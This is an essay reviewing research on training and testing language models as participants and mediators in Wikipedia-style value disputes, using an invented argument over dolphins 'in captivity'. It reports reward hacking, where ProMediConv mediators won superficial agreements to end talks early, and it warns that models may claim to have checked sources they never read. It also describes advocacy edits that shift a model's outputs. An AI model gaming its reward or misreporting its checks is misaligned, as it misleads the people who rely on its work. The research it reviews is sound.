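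| Elif | Most of them have lived there since birth, so nobody captured them. Could we just write "The park keeps twelve dolphins"? | in its care |
| Finn | Captivity. Ben, stop wasting everyone's time. | in captivity |

Ana then posts seven more comments making the same point, until Ben gives up. A closer finds consensus for "in captivity". Nobody answers Elif's suggestion.

The dispute is partly about values. All six editors know that the dolphins can't leave. Ana thinks readers deserve a word that makes this plain, while Ben thinks the word condemns the park. A developer could train a model on their argument in at least four ways.

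### Imitating the comments

If the developer trains the model to write each next comment in the thread, the correct answer after Elif's suggestion is Finn's insult. Training reduces this loss, added up over the words of the comment:

Loss = −Σ log p(word | article, thread so far, earlier words of the comment)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each word the editor wrote, so Finn's words count as much as Carla's. The model may also learn the wrong thing from the good comments. The training data contains Carla's report of a search but not the search itself, so a model could learn to write "I checked ten independent sources" without checking any.

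Developers already train models on talk pages this way. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of openly licensed text, including talk pages from the Wikimedia Foundation's wikis, and trained two models on a filtered version. The filters removed toxic language, probably including some comments like Finn's. The models did about as well as others of similar size trained with similar amounts of compute, but the tests covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, and didn't measure what the models learned about arguing. The training text also had no labels for which side had won.

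Fucci and colleagues prompt models to imitate editors instead of training them to do so. A model first describes an editor's habits by choosing from a list that includes "polite or hedging language" and "assertive or directive language". The prompt for writing the next comment then describes the model as proficient in Wikipedia's guidelines and shows how to cite policies such as NPOV. These instructions presumably make the model cite policy often, whether or not the real editor would have.

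### Preferring what prevailed

The developer can instead treat the result as a preference, with "in captivity" as the better wording and "in its care" as the worse one. The usual formula for learning from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If the scores r are 1.2 for "in captivity" and 0.2 for "in its care", the formula gives the first a 73 per cent chance of winning. Training reduces −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

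From this pair, the model might learn to prefer the words that independent sources use. It might equally learn to prefer the harsher word, the earlier one, or the one whose supporters were more stubborn. A developer is unlikely to teach only the first preference without many other pairs in which these preferences lead to different choices.

Pairing comments instead of wordings gives a worse training signal. If every comment from the winning side beats every comment from the losing side, the table gives eight pairs. Finn's insult wins both of its pairs, while Elif, the only editor who looked for wording that everyone could accept, loses all four of hers. Dev's string of abbreviations also wins twice, so the model learns to cite three policies without explaining how any of them applies. Ana may have won the argument through persistence, and adding Ana's seven extra comments brings the total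 to 22 pairs, 16 of which Ana wins.

Researchers have tried a similar method in science. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes using citations to build pairs and training a model to predict which item in each pair the community received better. This can teach a model what scientists pay attention to, which overlaps with good science but also includes fashionable topics and famous authors.

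Wording that survives on Wikipedia can influence a model even if nobody builds preference pairs from it. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines 125 edits by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group of advocates, including Gnauck, who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on 118 of the group's passages and another on 118 random Wikipedia passages. They then measured each model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, on animal-welfare text. The first copy scored 8.4 and the second 12.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model.

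They also estimated how much each passage affected the model's predictions. In all five runs, the ten passages with the most influence on animal-welfare questions came from the group. On other questions about the same organisations, the group's passages ranked no higher than expected by chance.

The experiment exaggerates what a few editors could do to a commercial model. The group's passages made up half of the text in the influence analysis, and the perplexity test seems to have used passages that the first copy had trained on. The comparison passages weren't about animal welfare, so the results don't separate the effect of the slant in the group's passages from the effect of their subject. The researchers also didn't test what a chatbot would say to a user. But the study suggests that if Ana and a few friends decide how Wikipedia describes dolphins, they may also have some influence on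 how models describe dolphins.

### Rewarding a predicted outcome

A third approach gives the model a point for predicting the closer's verdict. The model can earn the point here by counting four editors against two, without understanding anything they wrote.

The developer could also have the model take part in a discussion by writing a comment for one side. A second model, trained on past disputes, estimates that side's chance of winning before and after the comment. If the estimate rises from 60 to 75 per cent, the reward is 0.15. This trains the first model to maximise Mayfield and Black's measure of a comment's impact.

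The model would learn to do whatever moves the predictor's estimate. Predictors of this kind rely heavily on votes and tone, so the model might learn to vote early and sound certain. It would learn to do this for either side, since the reward doesn't depend on whether that side deserves to win.

Rewarding the model for a low predicted chance of escalation could reinforce comments like Ana's seven extra ones, although this reward seems kinder. Ben gave up without asking for mediation, so the record would count those comments as part of a success. The reward would also be least reliable for the opening comments, because De Kock and Vlachos's predictor did worse when given only part of a conversation.

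Setting up such a reward takes almost no work. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text of a dispute and told it to predict whether the dispute would escalate by replying with only a number between 0 and 1. A developer could use that number directly as a reward, although GPT-4o's predictions were only moderately better than guessing.

### Rewarding good conduct along the way

The developer can also score each comment for how its author behaves, regardless of who wins. Suppose a comment earns one point for evidence and one for proposing new wording, and loses one for an insult. Carla and Elif would get a point each, Finn would lose one, and the others would get nothing. Of the four methods, only this one gives Elif credit.

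It also attaches the reward to the comment that earned it. A reward based on the final result doesn't show which of the thirteen comments made the difference, so training may reinforce one that didn't, such as Finn's.

Language models can already do some of the scoring. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 label politeness, collaboration and dispute tactics. But a model trained on such scores could learn only to look well behaved. A model rewarded for polite phrases will thank everybody, one rewarded for evidence may cite sources it hasn't read, and one rewarded for proposals may offer a compromise on everything. A compromise suits Ana and Ben, who disagree about what a word implies. But if Ben had claimed that the dolphins were free to leave, a compromise would have put a falsehood in the article.

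Rewarding conduct still seems the best of the four for training a mediator, who has no side in the dispute. The developer would have to check the facts separately and decide what counts as good conduct. Giving a point for every policy cited, for example, would be a poor measure, because Dev would get the highest score in the thread.

### Four votes to two

Whichever method the developer chooses, recording only the winner hides the fact that two of the six editors disagreed. Suppose a model estimates p, the probability that an editor prefers "in captivity". A hard label sets the target q to 1 because that wording won. A soft label, which records how the judgements were spread, sets q to 4/6, or two thirds. Training reduces the cross-entropy:

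L = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

| Model's estimate p | Loss with hard label (q = 1) | Loss with soft label (q = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

With the hard label, the second term is zero and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training drives the model towards certainty. With the soft label, the slope of the loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. Training therefore drives the model towards two thirds, and the loss at 99 per cent confidence is more than twice the loss at two thirds.

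The same applies to the Bradley–Terry scores. The best gap between the two wordings' scores is log 2, or about 0.69, with the soft label, but a bigger gap is always better with the hard label.

A model trained on hard labels can still learn to be uncertain. If it sees 300 threads that it can't tell apart, and "in captivity" wins 200 of them, it will give that wording a probability near two thirds. But that figure is the share of threads won, not the share of editors who agreed. If every thread splits four to two and the majority always wins, the model becomes certain, because the labels don't record the dissenting third of the editors.

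A soft label relies on counting editors, which a closer isn't supposed to do, and it gives Finn's insult the same weight as Carla's ten sources. With only six editors, a 4–2 split would be compatible with support of anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent, even if they were a random sample. They aren't a random sample, because they chose to take part, and reweighting their votes can't supply the views of groups that stayed away.

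There is some evidence that keeping disagreement helps in training. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and they disagreed in 85 per cent of cases. The researchers used the ratings to train seven models to be less toxic, with five ways of handling disagreement:

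| Ratings used | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater per answer | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous ratings discarded most of the data, which may be why that method did so badly. Having less data probably doesn't explain the majority-voting result, because averaging also reduces the ratings to one label per answer and worked almost as well as keeping them all. Averaging still counts a rating from someone who found an answer very offensive, while a majority vote can erase it.

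But most people want less toxicity, so the study doesn't show that models trained this way would handle a real conflict of values better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, also did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time.

A developer could also track which kinds of people approve of a text. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes this for Community Notes, a feature of the social network X in which users write and rate notes that add context to posts. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a note, and the developer would reward notes likely to win approval across those types. Elif's "The park keeps twelve dolphins" might score higher than both of the disputed wordings. The paper doesn't report a model trained this way. A model trained on these rewards could also learn to please everyone by leaving out whatever they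 disagree about, and Ana would say that Elif's sentence does that.

### How editors make labels with Wikibench

A 4–2 vote doesn't show whether the two dissenters were slightly unsure or completely convinced. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that also records how sure each editor is. The researchers designed it after interviewing eight Wikipedia editors with experience of the site's AI tools, and tested it on damaging edits such as vandalism. Wikipedia uses models to flag these edits for volunteer patrollers to check. Editors had previously labelled examples for the models on a separate site, Wikilabels, where each edit went to one person working alone.

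Wikibench works like this:

1. A patroller opens the page that compares an article before and after an edit, as patrollers do anyway. A panel on that page asks whether the edit is damaging and whether its author acted in good faith.
2. The patroller answers, and can mark the answer as low confidence or add a note. This is an individual label, which only that patroller can change.
3. The first individual label also becomes the primary label, which is meant to represent the consensus.
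4. If another editor chooses a different label, a message encourages them to discuss it. Each edit has its own page showing everybody's labels, with a talk page attached.
5. Anyone can change the primary label, just as anyone can edit an article. The tool notifies the people who labelled the edit earlier, so they can object.

The tool never sets the primary label by majority vote. Editors can keep their individual labels after the group settles on a different one, so the record contains both the consensus and the dissent. In the dolphin dispute, the primary label would be "in captivity", and Ben's and Elif's objections would remain next to it.

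To measure disagreement, Kuo and colleagues count each "damaging" label as −1 and each "not damaging" label as +1, then take the standard deviation. Unanimous labels score 0, an even split scores 1, and a 4–2 split scores 0.94. They measure confidence separately, by the share of labels that editors marked as low confidence. Together the two measures separate four kinds of case:

| | Editors mostly confident | Editors mostly unsure |
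|---|---|---|
| They agree | Clear case | Borderline case that people see the same way |
| They disagree | Probably a real difference of view | Probably an ambiguous case |

Confident editors disagreed about one edit that split a link in two. Some called it damaging because it broke a style guideline. Others said it made the text easier to read and that the guideline wasn't strict.

This distinction would be useful in disputes about values, because a model should probably ask for more information when people are unsure, and describe both positions when they are sure and still disagree. But confident people may disagree only because one of them is missing a fact. One participant in the study saw nothing wrong with an edit that added a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee. A participant from Singapore had noted that the picture included a company logo, which made it a copyright violation, and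 the first participant then agreed that the edit was damaging. Confident disagreement that remains after people have talked is therefore better evidence of a real difference of view.

Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. Kuo and colleagues offered them $150 each and asked each to label at least 50 edits. All of them labelled more, and half labelled over three times that number. Fifty-seven per cent of the edits received labels from at least two people, so the "consensus" on the other 43 per cent was one person's opinion.

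The participants also changed the task. An argument about whether adding too many links counts as damage led them to rewrite the definition of damage so that an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse is "not damaging". They also wrote a warning that the data isn't a representative sample of edits and that any other use on Wikipedia would need a strong consensus.

Kuo and colleagues compared Wikibench's primary labels with existing labels from Wikilabels on 90 edits and found that they differed on 33. Five other editors then discussed those 33 on an ordinary wiki page without seeing either set of labels, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's. This is encouraging, but the sample was small. Wikibench's labels are public, and one participant worried that less experienced editors would follow the "big guys".

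### Two models change places

Kuo and colleagues used the 757 edits to compare two models that Wikipedia uses to detect damage. The older one, ORES, was trained on labels that editors had made for the purpose. The newer one, Revert-Risk, was trained on trace data (which edits other editors had reverted). The Wikimedia Foundation developed Revert-Risk to replace ORES, and its documentation says that it predicts reverts better than ORES in almost all scenarios.

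ORES scored 0.84 on Wikibench's labels at ranking damaging edits above harmless ones, while Revert-Risk scored 0.79. Revert-Risk was also more likely to flag harmless edits. In one case, an editor had removed vandalism and the vandal kept putting it back. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that the vandal would revert the editor, so it flagged the editor's repair.

By a standard approximation, the gap is slightly more than two standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. The source of the labels is a bigger worry, because twelve people made them, mostly for edits they came across while patrolling. ORES may also have had an advantage on the 90 edits from Wikilabels, because it was trained on Wikilabels data and could have seen some of them before.

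Even so, the reversal shows that a developer can choose the wrong model by testing it on trace data. Revert-Risk wasn't bad at predicting reverts, but that is a different task from finding damage. A model could likewise be excellent at predicting which side wins an RfC and poor at recognising a fair argument. The difference may well be bigger in disputes about values, where editors often revert harmless edits just because they disagree with them.

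Wikibench can't show how much bigger, because its participants labelled damage rather than moral questions. Nearly everybody on Wikipedia opposes vandalism, so its editors share a purpose that Ana and Ben may not share. A version for value disputes would need a different question, such as whether a sentence is fair to the people it describes. Editors might never agree on a primary label for that question, and then the individual labels would be the useful part.

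Purpose-made labels are also slow to produce, since a week of work covered so few edits. A developer can combine them with trace data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes this approach for Meta's chatbot, whose users can long-press an answer to give it a "love" reaction. The researchers trained one reward model on a million examples of answers with and without these reactions, and used it alongside one trained on expert annotators' preferences and another that penalises harmful answers. For Wikipedia, it is probably safest to use trace data only for training and keep purpose-made labels for testing, where a few hundred good ones are enough to reveal a mistake like the one with Revert-Risk.

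### When the labels change the rule

Disagreement between labellers can also mean that the rule they are applying is bad. Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues (2025) built a model to grade articles on the Dutch Wikipedia from A to E, which they describe in *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream*. Dutch editors had definitions for the best and worst articles, but had been discussing the grades in between since 2004 without agreeing on them.

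The researchers wrote a crude first scale, based partly on an article's length, and posted the model's grades for editors to criticise. The editors used those criticisms to write a better scale. Three editors then graded each of 100 articles, and their grades differed on 56 of them.

The researchers asked the editors why they disagreed, and found that several had been strictly applying a rule that any article above the lowest grade needs a source. These editors had given low grades to articles that otherwise seemed good, including some with sources in an older format. A majority vote would have produced 100 labels but hidden this cause. The editors moved the requirement up a grade and relaxed what counts as a source. The researchers then trained a new model on 160 articles labelled under the revised scale, and it chose the right grade, out of five, 81 per cent of the time.

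The same could happen with the dolphins, although article quality is an easier subject than abortion or bullfighting, and the Dutch editors wanted a scale. If editors kept disagreeing about "in captivity", they might conclude that Wikipedia needs a rule about words that an institution uses for itself. A model trained on the old verdicts would then be out of date.

### Training on arguments between models

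A developer can avoid the archive's ambiguous labels by having models argue with each other. *Self-Agreement* (2023) presents an early method for training a model to find agreement among diverse opinions without human-annotated data. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a model on whole negotiations.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas for the study. Some are matters of life and death, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, and others are ordinary, such as what to do about a coworker who takes credit for shared ideas. The study also used 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one who wants to spend as little as possible and one who wants the best quality.

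For each dilemma, the training went as follows:

1. The model, Qwen3-14B, takes one persona and a frozen copy of it takes the other.
2. They negotiate for up to seven rounds. After each round, GPT-4o-mini decides whether they have agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they agree, the model writes up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. The score is for "collective agency", the researchers' term for expanding everyone's knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.
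4. If they don't agree, the reward is zero.
5. The model repeats the negotiation until there are eight versions, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how a version compares with the other seven:

Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If seven versions reach agreement and score 4 while one fails and scores 0, the failure gets an advantage of about −2.5 and each of the others gets about +0.4. Training therefore strongly discourages failing to agree. It adjusts the probabilities of only the words in the negotiation, not the final summary, so that the model learns to negotiate and not just to write a good ending.

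The rate of agreement rose from about 91 to 97 per cent during training. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether the trained or the original model had better resolved the conflict in each of 100 new dilemmas. It preferred the trained model in 57 per cent of comparisons when each model always chose its most likely next word, and in 63 per cent when the models could vary their wording. The first figure varied by about ten points between runs, so only the second is convincing. The trained model also needed fewer rounds to agree, about 1.6 instead of 2.1.

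A third copy of the model, trained for collective agency without negotiation, did worse than the original at resolving conflicts. GPT-5.2 rated it better in only about 40 per cent of comparisons. This suggests that teaching a model good values doesn't automatically teach it to settle disputes, although the researchers didn't test which part of the negotiation training made the difference.

No people judged the results, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quick agreement may be a premature compromise. In one example, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One persona prioritizes the client's confidentiality and the other prioritizes justice. The trained model advises the therapist to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, and GPT-5.2 praises this as realistic. But there is hardly a dilemma if the client is willing to confess,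 and the advice doesn't cover what the therapist should do if the client refuses.

A model can argue the same invented dispute eight times, which is a big advantage over an archive. The dolphin thread happened only once, so nobody can find out whether "in captivity" would have won without Ana's extra comments. But when two copies of one model play the opponents, neither has a stake in the outcome, and they agree nine times out of ten even before training. Real disputes often end without agreement, and a model that gets no reward for honestly saying "we don't agree" is poorly prepared for that.

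### Has anyone trained a model on real disputes?

No published study seems to have trained a language model on the recorded outcomes of real disputes in order to make it better at handling conflicts of values. AI companies rarely disclose all of their training data, so one of them may have done it privately. The published work comes close in several ways:

- De Kock and Vlachos, among others, trained models on real outcomes, but only to predict them.
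- Kandpal and colleagues trained models on real talk pages, but without the outcomes.
- *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes training a model to write statements that small groups of people would endorse. The people were real, but the researchers collected their preferences for the purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues similarly paid people to write and score neutral answers.

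The closest example comes from legal mediation in China. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 972 real cases from published books about mediation, mostly disputes between neighbours, within families, or over work, land or inheritance. A language model extracted the facts and the relevant law from each case, then rewrote the case as a dialogue that had to stick to them.

The dialogues were used to train a mediator with two parts. One chooses a strategy, such as asking a party to see the other side's perspective, and the other writes the words. The mediator first learned to imitate the dialogues. It then practised on disputants played by language models, and a language model rewarded it for resolving the dispute. The mediator succeeded in 69 per cent of test cases before any training, 77 per cent after imitation and 91 per cent after the practice with rewards.

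The reward depended on whether a model judged that simulated people had reached an agreement, not on what had happened in the real cases. Mediators learned to exploit this. Wei and colleagues found that they sometimes got the parties to agree superficially without addressing all of their claims, which ended the conversation early and still counted as a success. On a separate measure of how far each party's attitude shifted during the mediation, an untrained model with a more elaborate prompt scored higher than the trained mediator, 1.09 to 0.99.

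These cases also aren't mainly about values. Neighbours arguing about a wall may both think people should respect property lines and disagree only about where the line is.

No one has tried this with Wikipedia, but probably not for lack of examples. Im's dataset contains about 4,000 formally closed RfCs, four times as many cases as Wei and colleagues had. Even if only one in ten is about values, that is about 400, more than the 300 examples Hoffmann and colleagues used. A researcher could train four copies of a model on those RfCs, one for each method, and have each copy join the same new disputes. The researcher could then count how often each copy cites a policy that doesn't apply, or repeats a point that someone has already answered, to see which had learned to argue like Dev or Ana.

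## Testing models as participants and as mediators

Researchers have tested ready-made language models in disputes far more often than they have trained models on real disputes. The tested models either argue for a position as participants or help the two sides agree as mediators. In the invented dispute over whether a marine park keeps its dolphins "in captivity" or "in its care", a model could participate by doing Carla's job of checking which words the sources use, or mediate by helping all six editors look for wording they can accept.

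A good participant gets the facts right, answers what others have said, and changes its position when it hears a better argument, but not just because an opponent is stubborn. This is different from behaving like a typical editor, because typical editors include people like Finn, who told Ben to stop wasting everyone's time. A good mediator describes each side's view in terms that side accepts, helps people find wording that fits both the evidence and their wishes, and admits it when they can't agree.

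The subject of the dispute also matters. People can often settle a conflict of interests by trading and a disagreement about facts by checking them. A model that is good at helping with both may still be no use to people who disagree about values.

### Writing the next comment

Fucci and colleagues tested how closely models resemble real editors. Their dataset, Wiki-Talkie, contains about 91,000 talk-page threads in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. In each test, a model had to write a real editor's next comment. The researchers described that editor in one of five ways:

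- only as a Wikipedia editor
- with a profile based on the editor's user page, which might give their gender, profession and interests
- with a list of the editor's habits, such as how they express disagreement
- with the same list, plus another model's reasons for including each habit
- with 5 to 20 comments the editor had written elsewhere

They tested four leading models, which they don't name. The models imitated an editor best when shown the editor's other comments. Profiles usually made the imitation worse, probably because the models brought in irrelevant personal details.

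Even the best imitations shared few words with the real comments. On ROUGE-L, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, no average was higher than 0.154. Low scores don't necessarily mean the imitations were poor, because any comment has many reasonable replies. Fucci and colleagues therefore focused on whether models and people did the same kinds of things overall. They had a language model label what each comment did, such as requesting or reporting a change, and its labels matched human labels fairly well, with an F1 of 0.76.

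The models asked for and promised changes more often than people did, and reported fewer changes they had already made. In the most extreme case, the share of requests was 18 percentage points higher than in the real comments. This may be partly because the models could not edit the article, so they had no changes to report. The paper's abstract also says that models give too many references, but in the detailed results this varied by model.

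Models also reacted negatively 2 to 10 percentage points less often than people, and their comments were rarely very negative or very positive in tone. The totals don't show whether that is a fault, because they don't distinguish between leaving out an insult and leaving out an objection. A model that leaves out Finn's insult improves on the original, but one that seldom tells Ben that "in its care" is the park's own advertising is a poor participant.

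Wiki-Talkie also has few long disputes. Its threads average a little over three comments and two editors, which Fucci and colleagues attribute to their decision to keep a thread only if every participant was in a selected group of editors with usable profiles. If each editor had a 50% chance of being in that group, this rule would keep about one in four two-person threads and one in 64 six-person threads, such as the dolphin dispute.

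The researchers didn't sort the threads by what people were arguing about, so many may concern dates or missing references rather than values. The model also writes only one comment, always after real ones, so it never has to respond to replies to its own comment.

### When models argue with each other

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, followed whole discussions to the end. In the original discussions, small groups of people worked on a logic puzzle called the Wason task. They saw four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and had to choose which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The correct choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, but most people get this wrong at first.

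Shao replayed 100 of these discussions with copies of a DeepSeek model. Each copy started from the answer one real participant had given before the discussion and had to argue from there. Shao ran the model in two modes, one for ordinary chat and one in which it reasons at length before replying.

Counting how often the people agreed was difficult because about a fifth of them never posted anything, while the models almost always did. If the silent people's original answers count as their final ones, only 24 per cent of the human groups reached full agreement. The fairest comparison is probably the 45 groups in which everyone spoke, where 51 per cent of the human groups agreed, compared with 85 per cent of the chat groups and 96 per cent of the reasoning groups. With so few groups, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is 19 points for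 chat and 30 for reasoning.

The models could agree and still be wrong. Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", keeping the logic the same, so that a model couldn't recall the famous answer instead of working it out. Nearly all the reasoning groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of them agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12 per cent with the original cards.

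Some of the agreement came from the discussion. When Shao hid the other copies' messages, the share of chat groups whose members all gave the same answer fell from 87 to 31 per cent. In reasoning mode the share fell only from 100 to 91 per cent, so those copies mostly reached the same answer on their own.

This is only indirect evidence about disputes over values. Copies of a model may agree on a logic puzzle because they all reach its right answer, but no comparable answer leads them to agree on whether "captivity" is a fair word. Shao also tested models on a discussion about values, in which 20 people in five groups in a Japanese classroom had debated the ethics of using AI in hiring. The models erred in the opposite direction, sticking to their assigned opinions more than the people had. Five groups are far too few to show a general pattern, but the result is a good reason not to assume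 that models always agree too easily.

On a real talk page, models would work alongside people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied groups of people and models who had to settle on a shared description of an abstract shape. Members worked in random pairs for 40 rounds, and partners saw each other's descriptions after each round. Compared with those in all-human groups, the final descriptions were 8 per cent more alike when one member in eight was a model, but 23 per cent less alike when a third were models.

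Agreement recovered when three quarters of the members were models, but by then the models were determining how the groups described things. Groups led by models listed triangles and squares where groups led by people described a sitting rabbit. Even when models made up only a third of the members, they contributed about 61 per cent of the words in the final descriptions.

Arguments over article titles also end with a group settling on a name, so a few models that all prefer the same phrase could have disproportionate influence. But people would presumably resist a name they thought was unjust more strongly than they would resist a name for a shape.

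### One opinion or two good arguments?

A participant that supports a bullfighting ban when talking to one person and opposes it when talking to another isn't much use to either. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) tested models for this inconsistency using 114,745 pairs of questions based on Wikipedia. They took article sections with titles containing words such as "Criticism" or "Scandals", and used a language model to drop those that weren't about a real division of opinion. The same model then wrote two questions about each issue, both beginning "Explain why". For example, the model being tested has to explain in one answer why it believes sweatshops harm workers overall, and in the other why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development.

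A judge, also a language model, reads both answers and gives a rating s, from −2 if they completely disagree to 2 if they completely agree. If the model refuses one question, s is 0. If it refuses both, s is 2. The final score runs from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × (average s + 2) / 4

| Model | Score | Refused both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 2.4% |
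| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 57.4 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | under 0.1% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 19.5 | under 0.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, before any chat training | 7.4 | 0% |

A model could get a perfect 100 by refusing every question, but refusals don't explain the gap between these models. Without the pairs that include a refusal, Claude Haiku 3.5 would still score about 71. The judge also scores consistent models rather low. When Gupta and colleagues gave it pairs of answers written to agree, it scored them at 82, while people scored a sample of them at 99.

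The more serious objection is that the benchmark may penalise a model for presenting both sides fairly. In the paper's example of a bad pair, one answer says that dangerous conditions trap sweatshop workers in poverty, and the other says that factory jobs are often a stepping stone out of it. Each answer also mentions a point for the other side, and neither contains the words "I believe". A student preparing for a debate would want both answers. A mediator needs to be able to write both, because it has to explain each side's view to the other.

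Gupta and colleagues partly anticipate this by counting two neutral answers as consistent. They can also reply that the questions are about the model's own beliefs, so opposite answers suggest that it is telling users what they want to hear. That seems right when a user wants the model's opinion. But many users who write "explain why" want the case for one side, and a model can make that case without endorsing it.

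The benchmark could test these abilities separately by asking the model, in three separate questions, for its opinion on an issue and for the best case for each side. The model's opinion should stay the same however the user words the question. The two cases should differ, and people on each side should recognise their own view in the case made for it.

VAL-Bench covers many disputes about values, including whether women should become rabbis and whether trainers should use shock collars on dogs. It also covers the quality of film remasters. But it comes from finished articles, not talk pages, so it measures a model's opinions rather than how the model argues with someone who disagrees.

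### Calming down a flame war

Mediators are harder to test because their success depends on what other people do next. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Moderation to Mediation* whether models could calm hostile arguments online. They used 737 threads from Reddit, not Wikipedia, taken from forums on subjects such as parenting, atheism and football. Some of these arguments are surely about values, but the researchers grouped them by subject, not by what people disagreed about.

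Models carried out most of the steps in this study. ChatGPT helped choose the forums, and Gemini picked out the most hostile threads and the two people who fought most in each. Three models proposed criteria for good mediation in each thread, and a fourth merged their lists. Three people then checked and edited the criteria, but another model did the scoring.

The twelve models tested got average scores between 7.8 and 8.4 out of 10. This narrow range may mean that all twelve were decent mediators, or that the judge gave about eight to any polite and sensible paragraph. Nobody who had taken part in the arguments saw the messages.

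Li and colleagues had a small model write the users' replies to estimate what would have happened next. The simulated users wrote fewer toxic words and exclamation marks after the mediator's message, but were about as argumentative as before. That could be a good result, since a mediator should want people to go on disagreeing politely. It could also show only that models reply politely to polite messages. Fucci and colleagues found that models write fewer negative comments than people do, so a model may not reliably simulate someone in a hostile online argument.

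There is better evidence from real people that a model can improve a conversation without changing anyone's mind. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a chat assistant in divisive political conversations. The assistant suggested messages to one person in each pair, who could use, edit or ignore them. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's position on the policy changed. Measuring only agreement would have missed these improvements, which suggests that agreement is too narrow a measure for disputes about values.

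### A refund for a basketball jersey

Several experiments compare models with human mediators in the same invented dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has left the other a bad review, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and who should apologise. The dispute is partly about the fact of what the listing said, but mostly about interests.

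In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read 1,782 recorded arguments between people playing buyers and sellers. At each step, it rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.5 for arguments that ended in deadlock and 3.2 for those that people resolved. The researchers then showed 106 people a message from GPT-4 and one from a person with no training in mediation; 71 preferred GPT-4's message and 35 preferred the person's. But the messages came from only 20 arguments, and the buyers and sellers never saw them.

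Untrained human mediators were then placed in 98 live disputes. The more a mediator's behavior resembled what GPT-4o would have done, the better the dispute went. This doesn't show that GPT-4o would have got the same results, because people who step in at the moments a model would choose may simply be paying more attention than others.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tests a model as the mediator. In every dispute, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. The mediator was either an untrained person or a pair of GPT-5 models, one controlling when to send a message and the other writing it. Some disputes had no mediator.

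| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% |
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have needed about 340 disputes of each kind to reliably detect a gap like the one between the AI and the human mediators.

The AI mediator seemed to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before it intervened to 0.18 afterwards, while the human mediators made no significant difference. However, the negative score combines anger, fear and sadness as rated by GPT-4.1, whose ratings matched people's only moderately for anger and hardly at all for the other two. For anger alone, the difference between the AI and human mediators was just short of statistical significance.

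The AI was also much more specific than the human mediators. It suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. One human mediator told the disputants that they "will have to make some compromises", while the AI proposed packages such as a full refund in exchange for returning the jersey and rewriting both reviews.

How much a trade can help depends on whether the two people want different things. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered. Hale and Gratch then compared the seller's list of points with the buyer's:

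Integrative potential = 1 − (buyer · seller) / (‖buyer‖ × ‖seller‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they give the issues the same relative importance. The buyer gave 57 points to the refund and 14 to the review the buyer had written. If a seller cared only about getting that review removed, the integrative potential would be about 0.77, and trading a refund for its removal would please both sides. With the sellers' average points, the potential would be 0.08, because both sides cared most about the refund. When the potential was high, disputants seemed to get more of what they wanted with the AI than with a human mediator, though for the two sides combined the result again fell just short of statistical significance.

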